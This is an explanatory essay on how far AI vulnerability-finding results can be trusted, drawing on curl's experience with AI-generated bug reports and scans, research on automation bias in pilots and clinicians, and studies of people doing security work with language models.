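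Curl had also left HackerOne, the platform on which it received reports, and it returned in March without the rewards. By April, Stenberg (2026) was writing in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now showed signs of AI use. According to a summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, the confirmed share of reports was back at 15–16%.

When someone asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the project had removed a financial motive for careless reports a few weeks earlier, so the tooling can't be the whole explanation. Still, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which a change in curl's own rules would not explain.

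As reports improved, their volume became the problem. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, about twice the rate of 2025. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) then announced an October release that would fix 22 flaws at once. Later that month, the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*).

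### Two scans of curl, counted in full

Curl's maintainers have also checked every vulnerability claimed in two scans by Anthropic's systems. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first, which someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for Stenberg. The report he received on 6 May 2026 covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms among them.

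He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others disagreed and attributed the low count to how secure curl already was. This view is plausible, because other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, which had already removed the easier flaws.

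But curl still had more vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, a weekly email, counts 18 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, and only one should be the flaw from the Mythos scan. The scan missed the other 17, except any that entered the code later or were outside the directories it covered. If it missed most of them, the number of findings, whether five or one, was a poor guide to how many flaws were left. This doesn't mean it was a bad model, since a single scan rarely finds everything.

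The second scan came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for open-source projects. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher had used it to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Stenberg called the report "awesome", though he thought an attack would usually cause only a crash. Curl then enrolled in the service, and on 5 November its maintainers received an email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities.

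Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the outcome for all 45. The team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, because the code was already correct and the proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

Precision on this list is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug counts. Curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more of the same reports as vulnerabilities a year earlier. An engineer who compares curl's 11% with Anthropic's 94.2% is therefore comparing two definitions as well as two sets of findings. Neither percentage measures the value of the September flaw, which may have justified reading a long list of minor bugs.

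### Flaws in the research literature

Academic papers usually describe their methods in more detail than company announcements do, but they can omit information readers need. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review for the security research conference NDSS 2026, examined 72 papers on language models and security for common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, fully or partly. Papers on detecting and repairing vulnerabilities had the most on average, while papers on secure code generation and on fuzzing (testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs) avoided them more consistently.

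The 72 papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers considered at least likely to be present. None discussed model ambiguity, which arises when a paper doesn't identify precisely which model it tested. Developers often release several versions under similar names, so a reader of such a paper can't tell whether its detection rate applies to the version they have.

A result can still be true despite a pitfall, and some pitfalls may have changed a paper's conclusions very little. The review also predates the 2026 models. But readers can't allow for a weakness that a paper doesn't mention, and vulnerability detection is the field where an engineer is most likely to look for a percentage.

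### The figures behind a reported success

Before expecting a similar result elsewhere, a reader needs to know which model produced it and when, what code it examined, and how many attempts it had. The reader also needs the number of reports, how many of them someone checked, how the checkers chose those, what they counted as real, and how many known flaws the model missed. The three fullest counts above still leave some of this open:

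| | Heelan, first test | Anthropic's dashboard | Stenberg on OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | o3, May 2025 | Mythos Preview and other Claude models, to November 2026 | Model not named, November 2026 |
| Code examined | 3,300 lines with one known flaw | Open-source projects | curl |
| Attempts | 100 runs | Not given | Not given |
| Reports | 36 | 37,966 candidates | 45 |
| Reports checked | All | 6,376 reviewed by outside firms, with priority for serious flaws | All |
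| Judged real | 8 | 6,009, including duplicates and "won't fix" | 5 vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs |
| Known flaws missed | The one flaw, in 92 of 100 runs | Not given | Not given |

The time needed to check reports also matters. The curl team spent several hours checking five reports, and a company whose staff know the code less well would probably need longer.

An engineer can fill some of these gaps by copying Heelan's method on their own code. They take a flaw that their team has already fixed, give the model the code from before the fix 20 times and the code from after it 20 times, and count the answers. The first set gives a rough detection rate and the second a rough false-alarm rate for the kind of code the engineer works on. If all 20 runs miss the flaw, the true detection rate is probably below about 14%. The flaw should come from private code, since a model may have seen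 a public fix in its training text.

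## Why a plausible answer is accepted: automation bias, anchoring and related biases

An engineer who has measured how often a model errs still has to decide whether to check each answer. For the password-reset function, that decision may take a minute. The engineer reads that the function is safe, follows the model's three reasons, resets the password of a test account, sees that it works, and merges the code. Several biases can influence that decision. Researchers have studied one of them, automation bias, since the 1990s, and much of the early work concerned aircraft.

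### Automation bias in the cockpit

By the 1990s, flight computers had taken over jobs such as working out fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. Psychologists working with NASA wanted to know what people would do when the computer was wrong. The term "automation bias" was in use by 1996, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Their 1998 study of pilots, *Automation Bias*, defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, the pilot relies on the computer's message instead of looking at the instruments.

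Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false fire alert. They had been reminded that five other indicators would show a real fire, yet virtually all shut down the engine.

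*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people who had a computer aid with people who didn't. A test in which every pilot has the computer can't show how they would have done without it. Eighty students "flew" eight short flights on a simple simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when their plane passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others.

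Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students working from the instruments without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against the other group's 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other students on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 events where it was silent or wrong.

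The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, although a glance at the map or a gauge would have exposed the mistake. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Telling engineers a model's error rate may therefore do little by itself to stop them from accepting wrong answers. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

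Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify each instruction had a significant effect on either kind of error. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing unannounced events.

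These students took part for course credit and lost nothing by missing a gauge. The effect may be weaker among people who do the task for a living. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks. Much of the evidence for the bias came from paid online workers judging matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

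Experts can also be swayed by wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI system 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The 7% depends on how often the advice was wrong, so it can't be used to predict how often an engineer would abandon a correct judgement.

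Automation bias may also depend less on the machine than its name suggests. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The label did not affect the clinicians' accuracy. An engineer might accept "it's safe" as readily from a senior colleague as from a language model.

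### From the answer to the merge

If the engineer merges the reset function because the model flagged no problem, that is an omission error. It would be a commission error if the engineer had noticed that the code never compares the token's owner with the named account, but dropped the concern after reading in the model's output that the function was safe. A false alarm can also cause a commission error, as when an engineer rewrites a sound token generator because the model flagged it as predictable.

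Skitka's students could read the correct answer on a gauge, but an engineer has to think of a test that would reveal a missing line, which takes attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributes automation bias, and the related habit of not monitoring an aid, to how people divide limited attention. An engineer with six other changes to merge that afternoon has little attention to spare for a function the model has already approved.

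Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first information a person gets. An engineer who rereads the code after reading the model's answer is likely to look at the three features the answer listed as strengths, and may miss that the token is not linked to the user. Writing down the requirements for a safe reset before reading the answer would help. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept advice.

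The model's explanation also gives the engineer reasons that are true and easy to check, so they may feel that they have checked the answer when they have checked only the reasons. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* claims that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible, but it does not measure the effect. In the research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. Liu and Gao also report that people who had fluent help with knowledge work felt that they understood a lot but learned the least.

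Fluent text can also change people's minds when they have not asked for advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the views in their texts and their own opinions moved toward those the chatbot suggested.

Confirmation bias can affect how an engineer words a question to the model. An engineer who wants to finish may ask "This is safe, right?", which invites agreement. A better question would be "How could someone use this to take over another person's account?", because it prompts the model to look for a counterexample. The same bias can lead the engineer to settle for a test with only one account.

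Once the test succeeds, the engineer has the immediate reward of closing the ticket, while any harm is probably months away and will fall mostly on the people whose accounts an attacker takes over. Psychologists call it present bias when people prefer a small benefit now to a larger one later.

These explanations overlap. An observer could attribute the merge to the engineer's trust in the model, to the three convincing reasons or to a wish to finish, and the choice would be partly a matter of opinion. The ICSE study mentioned earlier involved about 2,000 judgements of this kind.

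### Fourteen developers at work

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers (seven students and seven professionals) for an hour each. The developers thought aloud while working on their own or open-source projects with whichever model they liked; most chose ChatGPT. The researchers interviewed them afterwards and divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as editing code, running it or writing a prompt. Of these actions, 808 involved a model.

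To label the actions, the researchers started from a list of 239 known biases. With a cognitive psychologist, they kept the 90 that seemed relevant to working with a model and sorted them into 15 categories. They then discussed each action until they agreed on which categories, if any, applied.

They judged 983 of the 2,013 actions (48.8%) biased, including 456 of the 808 that involved a model (56.4%) and 527 of the 1,205 others (43.7%). Actions that involved a model made up 46.4% of all biased actions, although the paper's abstract gives this share as 56.4%.

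These are the eight commonest categories among model-related actions. An action could belong to more than one, and "undone" means that the developer later reversed, repeated or discarded it:

| What the developer preferred or did | Actions | Share of the 808 | Developers | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred a quick result | 156 | 19.3% | 13 | 29.5% |
| Preferred the automated suggestion | 102 | 12.6% | 10 | 21.6% |
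| Preferred familiar tools | 89 | 11.0% | 7 | 28.1% |
| Relied on what came to mind most easily | 80 | 9.9% | 8 | 32.5% |
| Favoured what fitted prior beliefs | 77 | 9.5% | 8 | 33.8% |
| Stayed fixed on a first assumption | 76 | 9.4% | 7 | 43.4% |
| Was too optimistic or pessimistic | 41 | 5.1% | 6 | 36.6% |
| Preferred their own work or judgement | 31 | 3.8% | 5 | 38.7% |

Automation bias belongs to the second category, confirmation bias to the fifth and anchoring to the sixth. In one example of preferring quick results, a developer pasted in styling code from ChatGPT while saying he wasn't sure it would work. It overwrote his code and broke the page, and he went back to ChatGPT to fix it. Another developer, building a data dashboard, pasted in a complete program without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with a second model's answers, and after seven minutes he had a version that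 ran without errors. A third got an error from ChatGPT's code for reading a file. She blamed the programming environment and kept copying the same code into new cells until she noticed that the file path was wrong.

The reset function resembles the dashboard. Both developers stop when the program runs, and for many dashboards that is good enough.

Some of the categories, such as treating a model as if it were human, apply mainly to work with models, but this explains little of the gap between 56.4% and 43.7%. Zhou and colleagues had first labelled the same actions with ten categories that predate language models, and the gap was almost as large, at 53.7% for model-related actions and 42.7% for the others. A more serious problem is that the labellers knew which actions involved a model, and the study's hypothesis was that models amplify bias.

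The statistical tests also treat the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people. A developer who copies the same failing code several times adds several biased actions to the count. The reported p-value for the gap, about three in 100 million, is therefore far too small. Under the older categories, 47.1% of actions were biased, close to the 45.7% that an earlier team found in 2020 among developers working without models. Models may have changed the kinds of bias more than their overall frequency.

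The labels also barely predicted which actions developers would undo. Developers undid 29.8% of biased model-related actions and 29.5% of all model-related actions, which implies a rate of about 29.0% for unbiased ones. Either many of the "biased" actions were harmless shortcuts, or undoing an action is a poor measure of harm. There is reason to suspect the second, because developers undo only the mistakes they notice. An engineer who merged the reset function during the session would not have undone it within the hour, so the study would have recorded no problem. Developers rarely undid actions in which they preferred the automated suggestion, which could mean that the suggestions were usually good or that the developers were not looking for faults.

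The figure for fixation is more convincing. Developers undid 43.4% of the 76 actions involving fixation, which came from seven people. The association was statistically significant, though the same caveat about independence applies.

Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 22 other developers, showing them a scenario for each of the 15 categories and asking how often such things happen. For eight categories, more than half the respondents answered "often" or "always". Two of those eight, sticking with defaults and seeing meaning in coincidences, were categories the observers had never seen. The preference for automated suggestions, which the observers had found second most often, was not among the eight. Developers may be poor at noticing their own deference to a model, or the observers may have been too quick to label it. For every category but one, at least half the respondents thought the effect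 on their work was negative.

The observers recorded the category that includes survivorship bias in fewer than ten model-related actions, but one-hour sessions were very unlikely to reveal it. The tasks included a game, web pages and database queries, and there was no answer key for scoring the developers. The study gives good examples of how people come to accept a model's answer, but it doesn't measure how often an engineer would accept a wrong verdict about security.

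### When skipping the check is reasonable

A developer who accepts an answer unchecked may simply have better things to do. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the check costs and what it would prevent. Let C be the cost of the check, p the probability that the answer is wrong, r the probability that the check exposes a wrong answer, and L the expected loss from accepting one. On average the check prevents a loss of p × r × L, so skipping it is reasonable when

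C > p · r · L

Suppose the engineer's time costs $100 an hour and, as in the earlier example, 10% of the model's approvals are wrong. Suppose also that a flaw in the reset function has a 3% chance of leading to an attack that costs $100,000, so that L is $3,000. A test with two accounts takes ten minutes and would expose perhaps 30% of the flaws that such a function might have. A three-hour review by a specialist would expose 80%. All these numbers are invented:

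| Check | C | p | r | L | Loss prevented (p · r · L) | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-account test of the reset function | $17 | 10% | 30% | $3,000 | $90 | Yes |
| Specialist review of the reset function | $300 | 10% | 80% | $3,000 | $240 | No |
| The same review where an attack would cost $1 million | $300 | 10% | 80% | $30,000 | $2,400 | Yes |
| Fifteen minutes reading a script that sorts logs | $25 | 10% | 80% | $50 | $4 | No |

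The inequality determines which checks count as "reasonable" in the definition of over-reliance. With these numbers, an engineer who skips the two-account test is over-relying on the model, but an engineer who runs the test and skips only the specialist review is not, even if the review would have found something.

As models improve, fewer checks will be worth doing. The two-account test stops being worthwhile once p drops below about 1.9%. But L may rise if attackers also use models to find flaws. If the chance of an attack went from 3% to 30%, the test would be worthwhile until p fell below about 0.2%.

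The same reasoning may explain part of the laboratory evidence. For a student earning course credit or an online worker paid by the task, L is close to zero, so they have little reason to check. This would account for the weaker results among experts on realistic tasks. In their summary, Liu and Gao also list the effort needed to verify advice among the factors that influence automation bias in clinical work. If effort were the whole explanation, though, people should check whenever checking takes almost no effort. Skitka's students needed only to glance at a gauge, and they believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. They were also busy with the joystick, so even a glance took some effort, but that hardly seems enough to justify following two-thirds of the wrong instructions.

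An engineer can also apply the inequality correctly to the wrong numbers. The engineer in the earlier example had heard of one flaw in 200 changes and inferred a success rate of 99.5%. With p at 0.5%, the two-account test appears to prevent a loss of only $4.50, so the engineer skips it. At the true error rate of 10%, it prevents a loss of $90, more than five times its cost. A warning about automation bias would not correct this mistake, because it comes from the engineer's incomplete record of past flaws.

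The engineer spends the ten minutes, but most of the loss from an attack may also fall on the company and its users. If the engineer's own share of the $3,000 is $100, the test is worth $3 to them and costs $17 of their working time. It is then reasonable for the engineer to skip the test, even though this is bad for everyone else. In that case a manager would do better to change who is held responsible for the result, or to make the test compulsory, than to teach engineers about bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

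### Rejecting correct answers

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. Experimental results are mixed, and in some experiments people prefer the algorithm's advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how people at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and members of the public responded to advice from an AI system. One group followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. But the experiment could test only commission errors, because participants never had to spot a problem that the system had not raised. It therefore doesn't cover a case like the reset function, where the model misses a problem that the engineer has to find.

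Zhou and colleagues saw both mistakes. One developer got a faulty answer from ChatGPT while debugging. When the model later gave the correct answer, he dismissed it, saying it seemed to be "providing the same thing again". Another was disappointed by one failure and stopped using the model for debugging. In model-related actions, though, the observers recorded developers preferring the automated suggestion about three times as often as their own work (102 times versus 31). This may be partly because the developers had all chosen to use models.

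An engineer can make both mistakes with the same tool, and first impressions may make either one persist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

An engineer's early impression of language models soon goes out of date. Suppose investigating a reported vulnerability takes an hour and costs $100, and fixing a real one prevents a loss of $3,000. Investigating pays if more than about 3.3% of the reports are real. At Heelan's May 2025 ratio of one real report to 50 false ones, an hour's work would have prevented an average loss of about $60, so ignoring such reports was sensible. If 94% of reports are real, as in the outside firms' reviews of Anthropic's findings in November 2026, an hour's work prevents an average loss of about $2,800, and an engineer who still ignores the reports because of what happened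 in 2025 is making an expensive mistake.

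## What studies of people doing security tasks with a model found

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people do security work better with a model, which can't be predicted from these biases alone. The tasks were writing code, summarising incidents, reverse engineering and investigating alerts. Researchers measured accuracy (how often people end up right), confidence (how sure they feel) and reliance (how far they follow the model, especially when it is wrong), though rarely all three in one study.

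### Early experiments on insecure code

The first experiments used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues at Stanford University gave 47 people small programming tasks in which a careless solution is insecure, such as encrypting text or putting user input into a database. According to Jha and colleagues' summary, developers with an assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident that it was secure.

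In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect. They asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Students with a Codex assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than about 10% higher than students without one.

The difference may come from the tasks. Encryption often depends on one choice, such as which library function to call, so a person who copies a bad suggestion gets the whole task wrong. Writing a list in C leaves room for many small memory errors, which people often make without help, so the assistant's mistakes may have partly replaced ones the students would have made themselves. Perry's participants also typed requests into a box and could copy a complete answer, while Sandoval's students got suggestions as they typed. Perry's team judged whether each solution was secure,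 and Sandoval's counted bugs relative to the amount of code. Finding out which of these differences mattered would require studies that change one at a time.

Both experiments are now dated, and the rate at which Codex suggested insecure code can't be used to estimate the rate for a 2026 model. The finding about confidence could hold for longer because it concerns people, but it also depends on the model. If a newer assistant does make a developer's code more secure, the developer is right to feel more confident.

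### Errors in incident summaries

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues studied a writing task at Google between July and December 2024. Eighteen Google security analysts took part, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. The researchers chose 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, coin mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. They gave the investigation notes to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, and asked it for a summary of two or three sentences.

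In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the notes and compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%), and for malware incidents they preferred it 79% of the time. They found factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of the comparisons and omissions in 35%. But in 41% of the comparisons, they credited the model with useful details, many of which the human summary lacked.

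Some of the errors were false assurances. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another claimed that a project's owner was working to improve security, although the notes did not mention this. A manager who read either summary might have thought the incident was less serious or better handled than it was.

The second experiment tested whether analysts could fix such drafts. They wrote 67 summaries from scratch and edited the model's drafts to produce 75 more. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but in so small a sample the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Reading the notes probably took up much of the time in both cases. Analysts rated editing as easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

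Two other analysts compared the edited summaries with the original human ones. They preferred the edited summary in 77% of 150 comparisons, rated the two equal in 11%, and preferred the original in 11%. This is a promising result for a model that was already dated when the paper appeared. But the original writers had produced their summaries during real work, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors knew they were in a study. The edited summaries were also longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264. Comparing the edited summaries with the 67 that participants wrote from scratch would have separated the effect of using the model from the effect of being in a study.

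The final comparison measured preference, and nobody counted the factual errors that remained after editing. There is some evidence that the editors were attentive, since they reported correcting at least one fact in 59% of the drafts, while analysts in the first experiment had flagged factual errors in 42% of the comparisons. Neither figure includes errors that everyone overlooked. Finding those would require checking every statement in the finished summaries against the notes, which would also measure over-reliance directly.

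The analysts who edited the drafts were less enthusiastic than the two judges. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought the model's drafts led to better summaries, five thought starting from scratch did, and three saw no difference. One analyst valued writing the summary because it let them check that the investigation had followed every lead. An analyst who starts from a model's draft may skip that check, and a reader comparing two finished summaries would not notice.

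### What novices and experts gained in reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts to reverse engineer two small programs. One was a server with its own communication protocol and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each had a security weakness that participants needed to find and explain. Each participant had a model's help with one program, which the researchers chose at random, and worked on the other without it. Participants could choose among several models, with GPT-4o as the default. The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025.

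The researchers scored each written solution from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the time taken. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without a model and 0.07 with one, which the paper reports as a 98.55% gain. The size of this gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives their unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the gain only about 17%. Experts averaged about 0.08 points a minute unaided and gained little from the model. Novices with a model were statistically indistinguishable from the experts. The measure mixes speed with understanding, so a person could improve on it just by finishing sooner.

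The experts' average combines gains on some parts of the programs with losses on others. Experts with a model worked more than twice as fast as those without one on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, but took at least three times as long on two functions specific to these programs. The model could recognise a standard algorithm from its many published versions, but the code written for the study had no published versions.

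Misunderstandings were equally common with and without a model, appearing in ten written solutions in each case. But three people, all using a model, reported a buffer overflow that did not exist after the model had suggested one. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes more data than a piece of memory can hold. The three suggestions concerned different functions, and the participants spent more than three times the average time on those functions. These are commission errors caused by false alarms. The participants could not run the programs, so they could not test the claim in the most direct way.

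The scoring system gave points for correct facts and did not deduct any for false ones, so a novice who explained the program well but added an invented vulnerability could still score well. Participants who used the "find vulnerability" feature more often tended to score lower, but they may have turned to it because they were already stuck.

The same caution applies to the amount of help people requested. The ten best performers with a model averaged 1.7 requests per function, and the ten worst averaged 3.4. Nine of the best ten made all their requests about most functions on their first visit. Asking early and then reading the code oneself may be a good method, or these people may have understood the functions at once and had no reason to ask again. One expert admitted to working less carefully with the model and missing important details. Several experts rated its features as more useful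 than their results suggested, so engineers' impressions of how much a model helps may be unreliable.

These findings describe people working with models from 2024. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine newer models working without a person. The researchers could rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or the open-weight Kimi K3 did more than one point worse, out of seven, than the best human group. The other six models were less consistent.

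An expert in late 2026 can therefore get help from a model that analyzes these programs about as well as a top human analyst. Comparing people with models doesn't show whether the expert would improve the model's answer or make it worse. The programs were also small, at under 500 lines each, and the newer models' training data may include them, since Basque and colleagues published them.

### Faster alert investigations and unchanged confidence

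The largest of these studies, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), took place in a simulated security operations centre. Its 148 participants worked in alert investigation or incident response. The researchers randomly assigned them to investigate with an AI product from Dropzone AI, or by hand with two standard tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Each person investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and the other about a series of failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords.

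People with the AI product finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), they were 97% accurate on the first alert, compared with 86% for people without it, and 85% accurate on the second, compared with 81%. If the groups were equal in size and accuracy means the share of people who reached the right conclusion, the 11-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the four-point difference easily could be.

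In its own summary, the Alliance claims "22–29% higher accuracy", but these percentages imply relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The Alliance may be using another definition of accuracy, but someone who reads only the headline would expect a much larger improvement.

Dropzone AI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product that the study tested. Its press release called the research "independent" but also described it as a partnership with the Alliance (Dropzone AI, 2025). Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* calls it a study by Dropzone. Random assignment prevented the more able analysts from choosing the AI group, but it would not correct for alerts that happened to suit the product. The study used only two alerts, a very small sample of what a centre receives.

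Both groups rated their confidence at between 3.6 and 3.7 on a four-point scale. According to Virtualization Review, this shows that the improvement did not come from over-reliance. The similar ratings do suggest that the product avoided the effect Perry and colleagues had seen, in which people became more confident while their code became less secure. But 15% of the AI group got the second alert wrong, and the group's average does not show how confident those people were. To detect over-reliance, the researchers would need to know when the product was wrong and who accepted its answer.

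The study also describes the AI product as protecting against fatigue. The completeness of investigations fell by 29% from the first alert to the second among people working by hand, and by 16% among those using the product. Fatigue may explain the declines, but the second alert was a different problem and may have been harder to investigate fully.

Every participant in the study started with an alert that somebody had already escalated for human review. The results therefore can't show what happens when a tool wrongly closes an attack alert before an analyst sees it, which is the error Tsegai and colleagues measured.

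### Routine questions and harder ones

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) set out to compare easy, medium and hard tasks. They ran two focus groups of master's students with security backgrounds, one of eleven students who worked unaided and one of ten who could use any language model. The tasks resembled questions from a professional certification exam and covered phishing, passwords, suspicious logins, log files and defences against different kinds of attack.

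The students with models generally did better on the easy and medium tasks. They ranked passwords more accurately and were more likely to choose measured responses to an incident, such as isolating the affected machines. Their largest gain on the phishing questions was on a legitimate message, which 88% of them recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided students. These details are unreliable, because the paper also reports that the unaided students scored at least 64% on every phishing question.

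Results on the hard tasks were mixed. On one question, the correct answer was to share information about threats with other organisations, but several students who could use a model chose automated responses or decoys. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that the models gave poor guidance on the finer distinctions between defences. This is plausible, but students in this group did not consult a model for every task, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a student followed a wrong suggestion.

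The study is exploratory, and Pekaric and colleagues do not claim that its results apply to security staff in general. It had 21 participants, the paper describes no random assignment, and the unaided group was on average more than four years older. The researchers also report that students who scored higher on a psychological resilience questionnaire benefited more from the models. That result comes from ten people whose resilience scores were nearly the same, so it is at best an idea to test in a larger study.

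The studies differ too much for anyone to combine their numbers:

| Study | People | Model | Main result | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 programmers | Codex | Less secure code, more confidence | Accuracy, confidence |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | Serious bugs at most about 10% more frequent | Accuracy |
| Kramer and colleagues | 18 analysts | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Edited drafts preferred in 77% of comparisons | Preference, errors noticed, amount of editing |
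| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | GPT-4o by default | Novices gained, experts gained little | Understanding, speed, use of the model |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 security staff | Dropzone AI's product | Faster on both alerts, accuracy up 11 and 4 points | Accuracy, speed, confidence |
| Pekaric and colleagues | 21 students | Any | Better on routine tasks, mixed on hard ones | Accuracy, variety of answers |

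In two of the studies, models helped most with widely documented material, such as a known algorithm or a question about passwords, and were less reliable with custom code and fine distinctions. The password-reset function involves both. Whether its tokens are random enough is a standard question, but whether the code links a token to the right account depends on how the engineer's own functions work together.

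Only Basque and colleagues directly compared novices with experts, so the finding that novices gain more depends largely on one study. Experts can also benefit. Most of Google's analysts were very experienced, and the summaries they produced from a model's drafts still won most comparisons, perhaps because expertise in investigating incidents does not make someone good at writing about them. In reverse engineering, by contrast, the model offered experts help with something they already did well.

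### How people can be right more often and share more errors

One focus-group exercise shows how a model can make answers less varied. Students matched four defences with four kinds of attack. According to the chart in Pekaric and colleagues' paper, all ten students with models paired redundancy (keeping spare copies of systems and data) with ransomware, and decoys with long-running intrusions by skilled attackers. They split evenly over the other two defences, so the ten students gave only two different sets of answers. Among the 11 unaided students, no more than six chose the same pairing for any defence.

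If the correct answers included the two pairings on which the ten agreed and one of the two ways to complete the set, the average share of correct pairings was 50% in the unaided group and 75% in the group with models. In that case, all five students who completed the set wrongly made the same mistake. The numbers are very small, and the paper's text contradicts its chart by stating that students with models often matched redundancy with the wrong attacks. Discussion within the group may also have made the answers more similar. Still, the chart is an example of accuracy rising while the remaining errors become more alike.

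The students' suggestions for preventing security problems followed a similar pattern. For managing passwords, 90% of the students with models recommended password managers, and 90% recommended two-factor authentication. Both are good recommendations, and the unaided students made them less often. But some unaided students proposed measures that nobody in the other group did, such as fingerprint login.

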